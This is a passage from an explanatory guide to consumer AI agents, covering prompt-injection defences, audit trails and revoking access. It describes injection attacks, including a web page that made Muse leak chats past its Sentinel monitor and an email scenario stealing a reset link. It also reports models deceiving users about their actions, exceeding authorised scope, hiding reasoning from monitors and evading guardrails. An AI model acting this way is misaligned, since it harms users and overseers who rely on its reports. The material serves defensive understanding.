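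By July this no longer applied, and the model had improved. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives single-attempt attack success rates of 0.7% on AgentDojo, down from 11.9% for the earlier model, and 0.3% on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, down from 6.1%. The seventeen-fold drop on AgentDojo in under three months is good evidence that training helps. But Meta also said the model trailed the best results in some situations, such as attacks hidden in files, and the report's list of prompt-injection tests no longer included web research, where the April model had done worst.

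Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on the Gray Swan benchmark, but the rate rose to 5–6% when the attacker had 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker can also target many people once each. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email to 100,000 agents would work on about 100. This is only a rough estimate, since attackers in tests tailor their messages to the target, and a mass email that fails on one agent may fail on all the others.

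Human attackers have had some success too. Ahmad and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and success rates against individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

All of these models are several months old. In October Meta described newer models called Muse Wonder and promised a full report with more safety evaluations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*). Meta still recommended that a person confirm irreversible actions.

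### How Meta prepared Muse for attacks

Meta's figures from April and July are for models without the other defences around Muse. Sheasha, the Meta vice president who described those defences at Muse's launch, wrote that the agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads". Meta therefore designed the system assuming that the agent might already be under attack. Besides the Sentinel, separate models check the main model's inputs and outputs for injections.

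Meta also runs a public bug bounty that pays up to $300,000 for a valid report of a weakness, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. These precautions are sensible, and the size of the reward suggests that Meta expects some injections to succeed. Meta's launch post doesn't give a success rate for attacks on the complete system, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to connect a mailbox.

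### Demonstrations and real attacks

The most serious public case involving Muse is a November 2026 demonstration by researchers at the security firm NebuSec, who showed that one malicious web page could expose a user's private chats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, adds that the page made Muse rewrite its own memories, and that the Sentinel didn't react while the chats went to an outside server. Fadilpašić describes a chain of flaws, so planted text may have been only part of the attack. The Sentinel's failure to react is more worrying than the model's mistake, because Meta built the Sentinel to contain the damage when the model fails.

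Claude's extension for the Chrome browser had a related weakness. In March, The Hacker News quoted Koi Security researcher Oren Yomtov as saying that any website could insert prompts into it "as if the user wrote them". Training a model to distrust web pages wouldn't help much there, because the text seemed to come from the user.

A user can also deliver an attack without knowing it. In an internal exercise in February, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a ready-made prompt containing an instruction to steal login keys. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repeat runs. CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it wouldn't necessarily stop this either. People who copy useful-looking prompts from websites into their agents take a similar risk.

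Two other Muse security flaws are often discussed, but neither is a known case of prompt injection. One, which an outside researcher reported through the bounty programme, could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta then strengthened its safety warning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). According to Columbus's *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (2026), the other flaw let malicious software already running on a Mac take control of Muse, and Meta fixed it within a day.

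Criminals put prompt injections in real email. Sublime Security's *AI safety evolved secure by design safe by measurement* says most of the injections the company sees try to persuade AI mail filters that a message is harmless. Attacks that take over an agent are more typical of researchers' demonstrations. Sublime sells email security, so it sees a lot of hostile mail but also has a commercial interest in publicizing the threat.

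*Agentic Email*, an essay from February 2026, reported no known major security breach caused by email agents. There still seems to be no well-documented public case of a criminal stealing from a consumer by injecting instructions into their agent. However, successful thefts could be hard to spot. Anthropic notes that once hidden text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

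### A hostile email that asks for a reset link

Suppose a woman lets an agent answer her routine email without asking her each time. An attacker who knows her email address requests a password reset for her account at an online shop, and the shop emails her a link. The attacker then emails her, asking the agent to forward the shop's message. If the agent does, the attacker can choose a new password and order goods with her saved card.

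| Defence | Does it stop the theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Usually | The model may recognise the trick, but the attacker can try again |
| Filtering incoming content | Often | A newly worded request may get through |
| Keeping passwords from the model | No | The reset link is ordinary text in an email the agent can read |
| Allowing only approved websites | No | The message leaves through her own mail provider |
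| Allowing only approved recipients | Yes, if the agent has no other way out | The attacker's address isn't on the list |
| Read-only mail, with a browser | Not reliably | The agent can't forward the email but could put the link in a web address |
| Read-only mail, with no internet access | Yes | The agent has no way to send the link out |
| Approval before every email | Only if she reads the prompt | She may approve it along with her routine replies |
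| CaMeL | Yes, if its rules protect recipients | The model that reads the hostile email can't send, and the software knows the address came from that email |
| Keeping reset emails out of the agent's mailbox | Yes | The agent has nothing to forward |

Hiding passwords fails here because the link works as a temporary password, and the shop has sent it in plain text. Muse's Sentinel might not help either. If her standing permission covered all replies, it could also cover a reply that sends the attacker the link, much as Robb's permission covered his address.

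*Agentic Email* describes an agent that can read email but can't send it or access the internet. The agent saves suggested replies for the user to review in a plain text file, where nobody can hide instructions in the formatting. According to the essay, this setup is much less capable than a full email agent. The user would have to send every reply herself.

A user who wants the agent to go on replying automatically can keep password reset messages and login codes out of the mailbox it reads, and let it write without approval only to a list of people she has chosen. Anyone else, such as a new customer, would wait until she approves the first reply. The list doesn't protect her if a criminal takes over the email account of a friend on it, because the agent is allowed to answer that address. The agent would have no reset links or login codes to send, but it could still give away anything else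 in the mailbox.

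## Keeping a record the user can check

An agent that answers routine email by itself sends messages its user has never read. If a client complains about one, the user needs to find out exactly what it said and whether anyone else received something similar. An audit trail stored where the model can't change it is better for this than asking the agent, because the same model that wrote the email would also write the answer. The trail records what the agent did and under what authority.

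### What one entry should contain

For each action, an audit trail should show the user what the agent did, when, to whom, with which data, under which permission, and whether she can undo it. Suppose the designer from the earlier examples lets an agent email reminders about unpaid invoices. A good entry for one email might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
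| Action | Sent an email headed "Invoice 114 is overdue", with a link to the exact text | The request it passed to the mail provider |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 9:02 am | Its own clock |
| Who acted | The invoice agent, through her Gmail account | The access token |
| Recipient | Daniel, an existing client, at his work address | The request |
| Data used | Invoice 114 and Daniel's last two emails | Its list of what it gave the model to read |
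| What started it | The weekly check for overdue invoices | The schedule |
| Permission | Reminders to existing clients, granted on 12 October, ending on 31 December | The saved permissions |
| Result | Gmail accepted the message | The provider's reply |
| Can she undo it? | No, but she can send a correction | A fixed list of action types |

Ordinary software can fill in every field without input from the model. The agent's reason for sending the email may be useful too, but the entry should label it as the model's own explanation.

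The data field is easy to leave out of a log because reading data changes nothing. Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, described a report from inside Meta about an agent asked to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. According to the report, the agent got around its guardrails and exposed the person's private iCloud photos. Pochampally and colleagues noted that several students in the Virginia Tech study were uneasy that OpenClaw had read unrelated financial documents while looking for a tuition deadline. A log that recorded only the agent's answers would have shown neither problem.

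The record also needs entries for changes to the agent's memory. If an attacker plants a false address there, the entry shows when it was added. A user who deletes her history after three months may no longer have that entry by the time the agent uses the address.

A log with full copies of every message gives a thief a second place to read the user's email. Links to the originals are safer, but they stop working when the agent deletes a message. For deletions, the log should keep at least the sender, subject and date.

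An agent that can run commands on its user's computer may be able to edit a log stored there. Records held by other companies are a useful check on that log, especially a card statement, which the agent can't alter. The Sent folder is weaker evidence if the agent has permission to move messages to the bin.

### Why the agent's own account is not a record

After the mail provider reports a success or an error, the model writes a message for the user, such as "I've sent the reminder". Nothing forces that message to match the provider's reply, so the model may write it after an error or without having tried to send anything.

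On 28 September, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). False reports do the most harm in that kind of work because nobody else saw what happened.

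The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI tests for false reports and acts on the results. It is also evidence that a more capable model can be less honest. Dots launched on the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and Jain's comparison doesn't show how often that model misreports its work.

A log of the agent's reasoning may not be enough, because it could be least informative when the agent misbehaves and the user most needs it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes mostly from tests in which it was told to try, so that evidence doesn't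 describe its everyday behaviour.

Invented details cause smaller problems. TWiT.tv's *What Is an AI Agent?* (2026), the notes to a programme in which presenter Mikah Sargent tried Muse, mentions an early review in which the agent gave a restaurant's phone number and later admitted making it up. That admission is no more reliable as evidence than Muse's explanation to Robb.

The record should show the agent's claims separately from outside confirmation. If an agent reports that it has cancelled a gym membership, the record could show that it opened the gym's cancellation page and that no confirmation has arrived. The job would stay marked "unconfirmed" until the gym's email came. The user would then know which claims to check, though a missing confirmation wouldn't prove that the agent had lied, since the gym may be slow to send one.

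### When the agent stops working

A record of an agent's actions doesn't show what the agent failed to do. For example, Paul's report, which Reuters published on the day Muse launched, describes a Meta employee who had asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Muse stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored other errors, and sometimes turned the monitoring off "for no apparent reason".

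This is one tester's account of software that Meta was still developing, and the company didn't immediately comment on the incidents. Paul also described a tester who found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon that they called it "the third participant". The monitoring failure matters because a customer who left the agent watching for tickets for 24 hours would have had about 1% of the coverage they expected, and their phone would have shown the same thing as if no tickets had gone on sale.

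Some gaps come from ordinary product limits. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* explains that a scheduled job won't run if 15 tasks are already running, if Spark is off or if the user's device is off. Cancelling the required subscription also pauses schedules. Expired logins and tokens can stop any agent's scheduled jobs.

Sargent asked Muse for a summary of AI news every Thursday at 9 am, and the job appeared in its list of scheduled jobs. The list shows what Muse is set to run, but the user also needs to know when each job last ran successfully.

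Engineers monitor unattended software with heartbeats, short messages the software sends at regular intervals to show that it is still working. A useful heartbeat for the ticket job would be "Checked 60 times in the past hour. Last check 8:59 am. The page showed 'sold out'." It is essential to include what the page showed, because an agent that has been logged out could refresh a login page 60 times and truthfully report that it was still running.

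A timer should alert the user when a heartbeat doesn't arrive, because few people notice a missing message. The timer has to run outside the agent, since an agent whose computer has crashed can't report the crash.

How soon the agent should report a failed check depends on how quickly the user could miss an opportunity. Suppose it checks for tickets every minute, and each check has a 2% chance of failing because the site is slow. An alert after every failure would interrupt the user about 29 times a day. If the failures are independent, waiting for three in a row cuts false alarms to about one every three months, and the user still learns of a real breakdown within about three minutes. Website failures tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent than that. For a weekly invoice check, an alert by the end of the day would be soon enough.

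The user can also test whether the agent is doing its job. If the agent is supposed to flag messages from the school, for example, the user can send a harmless message that meets the rule and see whether it gets flagged. The test is worth repeating after a password change, which often breaks the agent's connection to an account.

### Who appears to have acted

When the designer's agent sends a reminder, the message goes into her Sent folder and Daniel sees her name as the sender. Google's record of which program used the token doesn't appear in the email, and a website the agent logs into with her password may have no such record. A few months later, she might not be able to tell whether she or the agent offered a client a discount.

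Workplace products handle this better. Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent that works in a company's chat channels, uses separate service accounts there, so each connected tool logs its actions under the agent's own identity. Its code changes link back to the conversation that led to them. Microsoft can give business agents their own identities and log their sign-ins. Mistral's *Audit logs* describes a system that records the time, event and actor for each entry, where the actor can be a person, a program's key or the system itself. Mistral offers these logs only on its Enterprise plans.

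Even the workplace records have gaps. Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* says that no single log lists every task and who asked for it, so an administrator has to assemble that information from the connected services.

A consumer can give the agent its own email address. Everything in that account's Sent folder would then be the agent's work, and recipients would see a different sender. Some clients might ignore an unfamiliar address, and this doesn't work for a marketplace or bank account that permits only one user.

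The other question is whether recipients should know that an agent wrote to them. If Usman had known that "Yep I'm here!" came from software, he would have had good reason to ask for confirmation before taking his family to Robb's building. Labeling an agent's messages also lets people decide what to reveal. A friend may write about her health to someone she trusts without wanting an AI company's model to read it, but a label on the reply would arrive after the model had read her first message.

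There are reasonable objections to labelling messages. Recipients may take an accurate message less seriously because it is labelled. Criminals can also learn from the label that an agent reads the mailbox, which helps them plan a prompt injection. And if people label every message that AI helped to write, recipients will learn little from the label about whether a person checked the message.

One sensible rule is to label emails that no person reviewed before the agent sent them. An email whose wording the user approved doesn't need a label, because it is the user's own message regardless of who drafted it. For the rest, a line such as "Sent by my AI agent. I haven't read this, so please confirm any dates with me" lets the recipient know what to check. The label makes an attack slightly easier because it reveals that an agent is sending emails unreviewed, but an attacker can already send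 test messages to see whether an agent replies.

The need for a label also depends on the message. Platformer's Casey Newton tested a dot that declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. A producer can act on a refusal whoever wrote it, but a bookkeeper has more reason to want to know who wrote answers that will go into someone's accounts.

The law covers some of these messages. California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and encourage a sale or influence a vote. It requires intent, so a seller who didn't realise that his agent was passing for him might not have broken it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from August 2026, instead requires the makers of systems intended to interact directly with people to design them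 to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent negotiating with a buyer fits that description fairly well. It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent that occasionally sends an email from its user's own account, although the recipient has even less chance of guessing that AI sent it.

### What current products show

Consumer agents show more than they did a year ago, but they don't all record the same things.

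| Product | Past actions | Planned actions | Keeping or exporting the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | An activity view, which Meta calls part of a "complete audit trail" | A list of scheduled jobs | Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention export |
| Gemini Spark | Completed steps, and files read or updated | The current step, planned steps and schedules | Deleted tasks aside, Gemini activity lasts 18 months by default |
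| ChatGPT's browser agent | Chats, browsing history and screenshots | The conversation | Kept until the user deletes it |
| Claude Tag, for workplaces | Entries in each connected service's log | Every scheduled routine | Some organisations can export an hourly file of outgoing network calls |

Spark's list of files is the most useful detail for privacy because it includes files the agent read but didn't change. A user can click a file's name to open it. To undo an action in Gmail, Calendar or Google's other office services, the user can follow a link in Spark's confirmation to the right place, but she has to reverse the change herself.

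Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Anyone who uses an agent for business records should probably choose a longer setting. OpenAI keeps screenshots from its browser agent, which can show how a shop's page looked when the agent placed an order. The screenshots are good evidence in a dispute but slow to search.

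OpenAI and Google have long let people download their account data, but an archive of conversations is a poor substitute for a table of actions that a user could sort by date, recipient or permission.

Meta promises a record of "everything" Muse has done. While Muse planned a day trip, Sargent could watch its searches and choices in the activity view, which shows that the view works for research but not that it is complete. There seems to be no published test that compares a consumer agent's log with an independent record of its actions. A user can run a small version in ten minutes by asking the agent to read one file, change another, send an email to a second address and try to open a web page that doesn't exist, then checking whether all four actions appear in the log.

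Google tells Spark's users to monitor tasks regularly and calls active supervision the most important protection. It warns that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a scheduled task runs while they are offline. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company added detail in July to the notifications Spark sends when it needs input. The added detail helps when the agent detects that it is stuck, but not when a job fails to start.

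### If nobody reads the log

Most people will never read an activity log. People who approve dangerous commands without reading them are unlikely to study a list of harmless ones, and Sargent's advice to look at the log "once in a while" is probably the most anyone will do. Pochampally and colleagues propose a running log of every file an agent touches, but warn that people will ignore one that is too detailed.

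An unread log still has some value, but only after somebody else has found a mistake. If a client complains in March, the designer can use the log to find and correct every similar email. A shop or card company may also want to see what she authorised.

For users to find mistakes earlier, the software has to show them a few entries without being asked. It can send a daily digest, an immediate alert about an unusual action, or a random sample of routine actions. The best choice depends on how long the user has to fix the problem. An alert makes sense when an agent emails an attachment to a stranger at 3 am. If the agent archives a school newsletter that includes a form to return, the evening digest is soon enough, but a weekly digest might arrive after the form is due.

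The model shouldn't decide alone what counts as unusual. If it misclassifies a school newsletter as advertising, it will also rate the newsletter as not worth mentioning. Simple rules avoid this problem by flagging any new recipient, new kind of action, new note in memory, or message from someone the user has written to before. The model can add to the flagged items but shouldn't be able to remove any. Attackers may still design an action that looks routine, so ordinary software should also pick some entries at random for the user to check.

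### 700 actions in two minutes

Suppose the designer's agent takes 100 actions a day. In a week it files or archives 665 messages and sends 35 emails under her standing permission. Reading the whole log would take her 93 minutes at eight seconds an entry, which is roughly how long participants in Yan's simulated day took to answer a prompt. The software could show her 15 items instead.

| What she sees | Actions in this group | Items to read | Time |
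|---|---|---|---|
| One line on whether every scheduled job ran | None | 1 | 8 seconds |
| Emails that contain a date or an attachment | 5 | 5 | 40 seconds |
| Archived messages from people she has written to | 4 | 4 | 32 seconds |
| A random sample of everything else | 691 | 5 | 40 seconds |
| Total | 700 | 15 | 2 minutes |

The group sizes are invented, and a busier week would produce more exceptions. The third row is the most useful for a mailbox. It would have caught the school newsletter if the parent had ever emailed the school, whereas a random sample of five from several hundred messages would almost certainly have missed it.

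The sample is better at finding broad misunderstandings than occasional mistakes. If the agent has handled a third of the 691 routine actions wrongly, five random entries have an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. If it has handled 2% wrongly, the chance is only about 10% in any one week. Over a year of weekly samples, the chance of catching at least one rises above 99% if the error rate stays the same and the user recognises the mistakes.

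At $25 an hour, the review costs about 83 cents a week. The four archived messages are worth moving to a daily digest because one may have a deadline, and a failed job should trigger an immediate alert. Everything else can wait for Sunday. If she finds a mistake in the random sample, she should check more actions of the same kind before deciding it was an isolated error.

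## Withdrawing access and undoing mistakes

Suppose the designer finds in her Sunday review that the agent has been archiving emails from clients. Pressing "Pause" in the app doesn't end the agent's access to her mailbox, because its software still holds the token. Anything it copied from the mailbox also stays on the maker's servers. She has to take two separate steps to revoke the permission, which means ending it so that the agent can no longer use it, and to delete the copies.

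### Five acts that users confuse

| What the user does | Where | How soon it works | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses the agent | The agent's app | Usually before the next step | All access, schedules, logins and memory |
| Cancels a task | The agent's task list | Usually before that task's next step | Every other task, and all access |
| Disconnects a service | The agent's settings | Usually at the agent's next request | Copied data, website logins and perhaps the token |
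| Invalidates the token | The security settings of the mail provider or shop | At once, or within about an hour | Copied data and website logins |
| Deletes copied data | The agent maker's settings, or a request to the maker | Minutes to weeks | The connection, which can supply new copies |

Pausing or cancelling can't recall a request that has already reached the mail provider, so one more email may go out after the user presses the button. Cancelling also stops only the chosen task. If the agent sorts old mail under one task and answers new mail under another, it can still write to people after the user cancels the sorting.

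When a user disconnects a service from an agent, the agent's maker often asks the provider to cancel the token. If the maker only deletes its own copy, a thief who had already stolen the token could keep using it. The user can check the provider's list of connected apps. Google has one, and so do much smaller services. Dynamoi's *Connected Apps* (2026) describes a list where customers can review and disconnect ChatGPT and other assistants. Some providers check every request against their current list, so cancellation works immediately. Others accept a cancelled access token until it expires, often after an hour, but won't issue a new one.

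Neither step affects the agent's access to a website it logged in to with a password. The site has given the agent's browser a cookie, a small file that keeps it logged in, and the agent can use the account until the cookie expires or somebody clears it. Changing the password doesn't always end the old session, though many sites have a button that logs out every device. If the user saves the new password in a password manager still connected to the agent, the agent may be able to log in with it.

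Scheduled jobs can also remain after the user disconnects an account. A weekly invoice check that can no longer read the mailbox may fail every Monday without anyone noticing, then start working again when the user reconnects the account for another purpose.

Logging out of the agent's app doesn't withdraw the agent's access either. ChatGPT has a page where users can end their active sessions on other devices, but according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026), the page doesn't manage connected apps. Ending those sessions therefore leaves the agent connected to the user's mailbox.

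### What dots and Muse let users withdraw

The controls for dots are in several menus. The table is based mainly on Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Xcelcor checked the menu names against OpenAI's help pages on 3 December.

| What the user wants to end | Where to do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The dot's work | "Pause" in the dot's profile menu | Every connection and login |
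| Access to a connected app | The app's connection settings | Chats, saved files and memories |
| A login to a website | "Cookies" in the cloud browser settings | The connection to the password manager |
| Access to 1Password, a password manager | "Disconnect" in the password settings | Websites where the dot is still logged in |
| Memory sharing with ChatGPT | ChatGPT's memory setting | Everything the dot has already received |

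The last row is the hardest to fix. Turning off memory sharing stops new information from passing between ChatGPT and the dot, but Sataua reported that OpenAI doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI tells users that they "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". A user therefore can't check whether a hostile email has planted a false address in those memories. She can ask OpenAI to delete or correct personal information, but the dot may use the false address before OpenAI responds.

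OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that disconnecting an app doesn't delete memories, and that turning memory off doesn't disconnect the app. To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and any file or connected app that contains it. OpenAI warns that deletion can take time and that it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

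Meta promises that users can disconnect a service from Muse at any time and tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Muse stores the data and credentials for connected services on the user's virtual machine, but Meta didn't state in its launch announcement whether disconnecting a service deletes them. Users make requests to forget something in the chat, so it's worth asking Muse about the same fact a day later to see whether it is gone.

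Meta handles disconnection better for its AI glasses. When someone disconnects an app, the company removes the associated data from Meta AI, according to Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses*. Most people probably expect disconnecting an app to remove its data in every product.

### Instinct's retained emails

Complaints in August 2026 about an agent called Instinct show how easily users can mistake an agent's use of saved copies for continued access to their accounts. Claire Vo, an AI product founder, reported that Instinct, which Spear Street Technology was still testing privately, had summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), Instinct was searching copies it had kept, the last of which reportedly dated from before the disconnection, and nobody has confirmed that it still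 had access to Vo's Gmail.

The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), instead describes Instinct as still accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access. That would be a much worse fault, because the revocation itself would have failed. The dates of Vo's emails support the milder account.

After disconnecting an agent, a user can test whether it still has access to her mailbox or is only using saved copies. She sends herself an email that contains an unusual word and asks the agent to find it. If the agent finds the email, it still has some route into the mailbox. If it finds only older messages, it is probably using copies.

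Spear Street later said it took the testers' security concerns seriously and had changed Instinct to block certain actions. The AI Incident Database reports this reply alongside a different complaint, from the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, who said Instinct had sent a harmless email from her account without asking. The reply fits her complaint better than Vo's, because blocking an action does not delete stored copies.

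Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after the incident, separates revoking access from deleting data. Users can revoke access to their Google account in the settings or by asking the agent. The settings are safer because a model told to disconnect itself could report success without having done it. To remove data Instinct has already collected from Google, users can request its deletion or delete their whole Instinct account. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table* adds that, according to one tester, Instinct later added a setting for deleting external data. Captain Compliance sells privacy software and was relaying a social media post, so users should check for the setting themselves.

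Some uses of data can't be reversed. Users can opt out of having Instinct train AI models on their information, but only from then on, and the company may keep using models it has already trained. It says it doesn't train models on data from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, so this limit matters more for what users type or share in other ways.

The benefits of keeping copies don't justify a searchable archive of a user's mail after she has withdrawn permission to read it. An agent can search copies faster than the original mailbox, and a user whose login has merely expired wouldn't want to lose months of organised notes. These are good reasons to ask a user when she disconnects whether to keep the copies, or to keep them for a week in case she changes her mind.

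### Making withdrawal the default

Most people won't go through five menus to withdraw access, particularly from an agent they have stopped using. Makers can design the software so that access ends, or damage stays small, even if the user does nothing, but every such design has a drawback.

| Design | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | How long a forgotten permission lasts | A bill may go unpaid when access lapses |
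| Renewal after disuse | Access for people who have abandoned the agent | An agent that works well unnoticed may stop |
| Stop control on the phone | The time between noticing a problem and ending it | Jobs may be left half-finished |
| Rate limit | The damage done each minute | Large jobs take hours |
| Trash instead of deletion | Permanent losses | Mail the user wanted gone stays readable for weeks |
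| Delayed sending | Messages that nobody can recall | Replies arrive late |

Expiry would most help people who connected a mailbox to Muse, lost interest within a week and left it connected. Under a 90-day limit, a permission that the user forgets halfway through stays open for another 45 days instead of indefinitely. But suppose a user's permission for the agent to pay household bills ends on 31 December, and an electricity bill is due on 5 January. The agent correctly does nothing, and she pays a late fee. The software can reduce this risk by warning her two weeks ahead and naming the jobs that will stop. It could also let the permission to pay expire before the permission to read, so that the agent can still tell her about the bill.

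A user with ten connections that expire every 90 days will get about 40 renewal prompts a year and may approve them all without reading. Access to a calendar can reasonably last longer than access that lets an agent send messages or spend money.

Google already cancels a program's long-lived token if the program hasn't used it for six months. This rarely helps with an always-on agent, which may keep checking the mailbox every morning long after the user has forgotten the agent. Counting from the user's last activity would be better, as Android does when it removes permissions from apps that the phone's owner hasn't used for a few months. But a satisfied user may have no reason to open the app, so reading the agent's daily digest should also count as activity, and the agent should send a warning before it loses access.

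Users must be able to stop an agent from wherever they are, which Summer Yue could not do. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users can pause a dot "at any time", but the button is inside a menu on the dot's profile page. Putting it in every notification would save time when something is going wrong. The software, not the model, should carry out the stop and then list anything unfinished. Without that list, a user who stops a travel booking may not realise that she has a flight but no hotel.

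### Twelve minutes of deletions

Suppose an agent misreads its instructions and starts deleting 20 emails a minute. The user takes ten minutes to notice and two more to stop it, so she loses 20 × 12 = 240 emails. A limit of two deletions a minute would reduce the loss to 24.

If the agent moves the emails to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, as Gmail's does, she can recover all of them whichever speed the agent deletes at, and the rate limit only saves her some sorting. But the folder protects her only if she notices within 30 days and the agent can't empty it. An agent with full access to Gmail, or to a browser logged in as her, could empty it.

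Nobody can retrieve a sent email from the recipient's mailbox in the same way. The table shows how many emails would be unrecoverable if the agent ran for the same 12 minutes, assuming the stop control also cancels messages waiting to be sent.

| What the agent does | At 20 a minute | At two a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes emails permanently | 240 | 24 |
| Moves emails to a 30-day trash folder | 0 | 0 |
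| Sends emails immediately | 240 | 24 |
| Sends emails after a 10-minute delay | 40 | 4 |
| Sends emails after a 15-minute delay | 0 | 0 |

A delay before sending messages prevents all the damage only if it is longer than the user needs to notice and stop the agent. Fifteen minutes would be acceptable for an invoice reminder but would irritate a buyer waiting outside and asking which bell to ring. The software could hold only messages that have attachments or go to new recipients, and send the rest immediately.

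Rate limits and short delays offer little protection while the user is asleep. In eight hours, an agent limited to two deletions a minute can delete 960 emails, and a 15-minute delay on outgoing messages is too short for the user to wake up and cancel them. A limit on the total works better at night. For example, the agent could have to stop after 50 deletions until the user approves more. Both kinds of limit also get in the way of legitimate large jobs. Clearing 2,000 old newsletters at two a minute takes almost 17 hours, so the user needs a way to lift the limits for that job alone.

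### What to do when an agent goes wrong

The order of the steps matters, because some of them destroy evidence or leave the agent a way back in.

1. Stop the agent by pausing it. Don't delete it yet, because that may also delete the record of what it did.
2. Revoke its access at the service, starting with the mailbox, since an agent that can read mail can also read password reset links. Use the mail provider's own security page and check that the agent has disappeared from the list.
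3. Change the passwords the agent has used or could have read. Disconnect the password manager first, so that the agent doesn't get the new ones. Then log out every device on each site and clear the cookies in the agent's browser.
4. Save the record. Take screenshots of the activity log, the original instruction and the saved permissions, and keep copies of any messages the agent sent. Restoring deleted mail changes the mailbox, so this comes before any repairs.
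5. Undo what can be undone, beginning with anything that has a deadline. Look for changes that keep working after the agent has gone, such as a shared folder link, a paid membership or a rule that forwards mail to another address. The mail provider runs forwarding rules itself, so cancelling the agent's token doesn't stop them.
6. Warn the people affected. Tell them which message was wrong, what they should ignore and whether the agent revealed anything about them.
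7. Dispute any payments, first with the shop and then with the card issuer. The deadline for reporting a debit card problem can be as short as two business days, so this shouldn't wait until the weekend.

Stopping the agent and revoking its access should take only a few minutes. After that, the user can change the order of the remaining steps if someone is about to act on a false message. For example, if a buyer is already driving to her home or a client is about to pay into the wrong account, she should phone them before changing any passwords.

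Before using the agent again, she should remove the saved permission or memory that caused the problem and grant narrower access. She should also start a new task instead of reopening the old one, because an old session can keep its permissions, as Claude Cowork sessions did with folder access.
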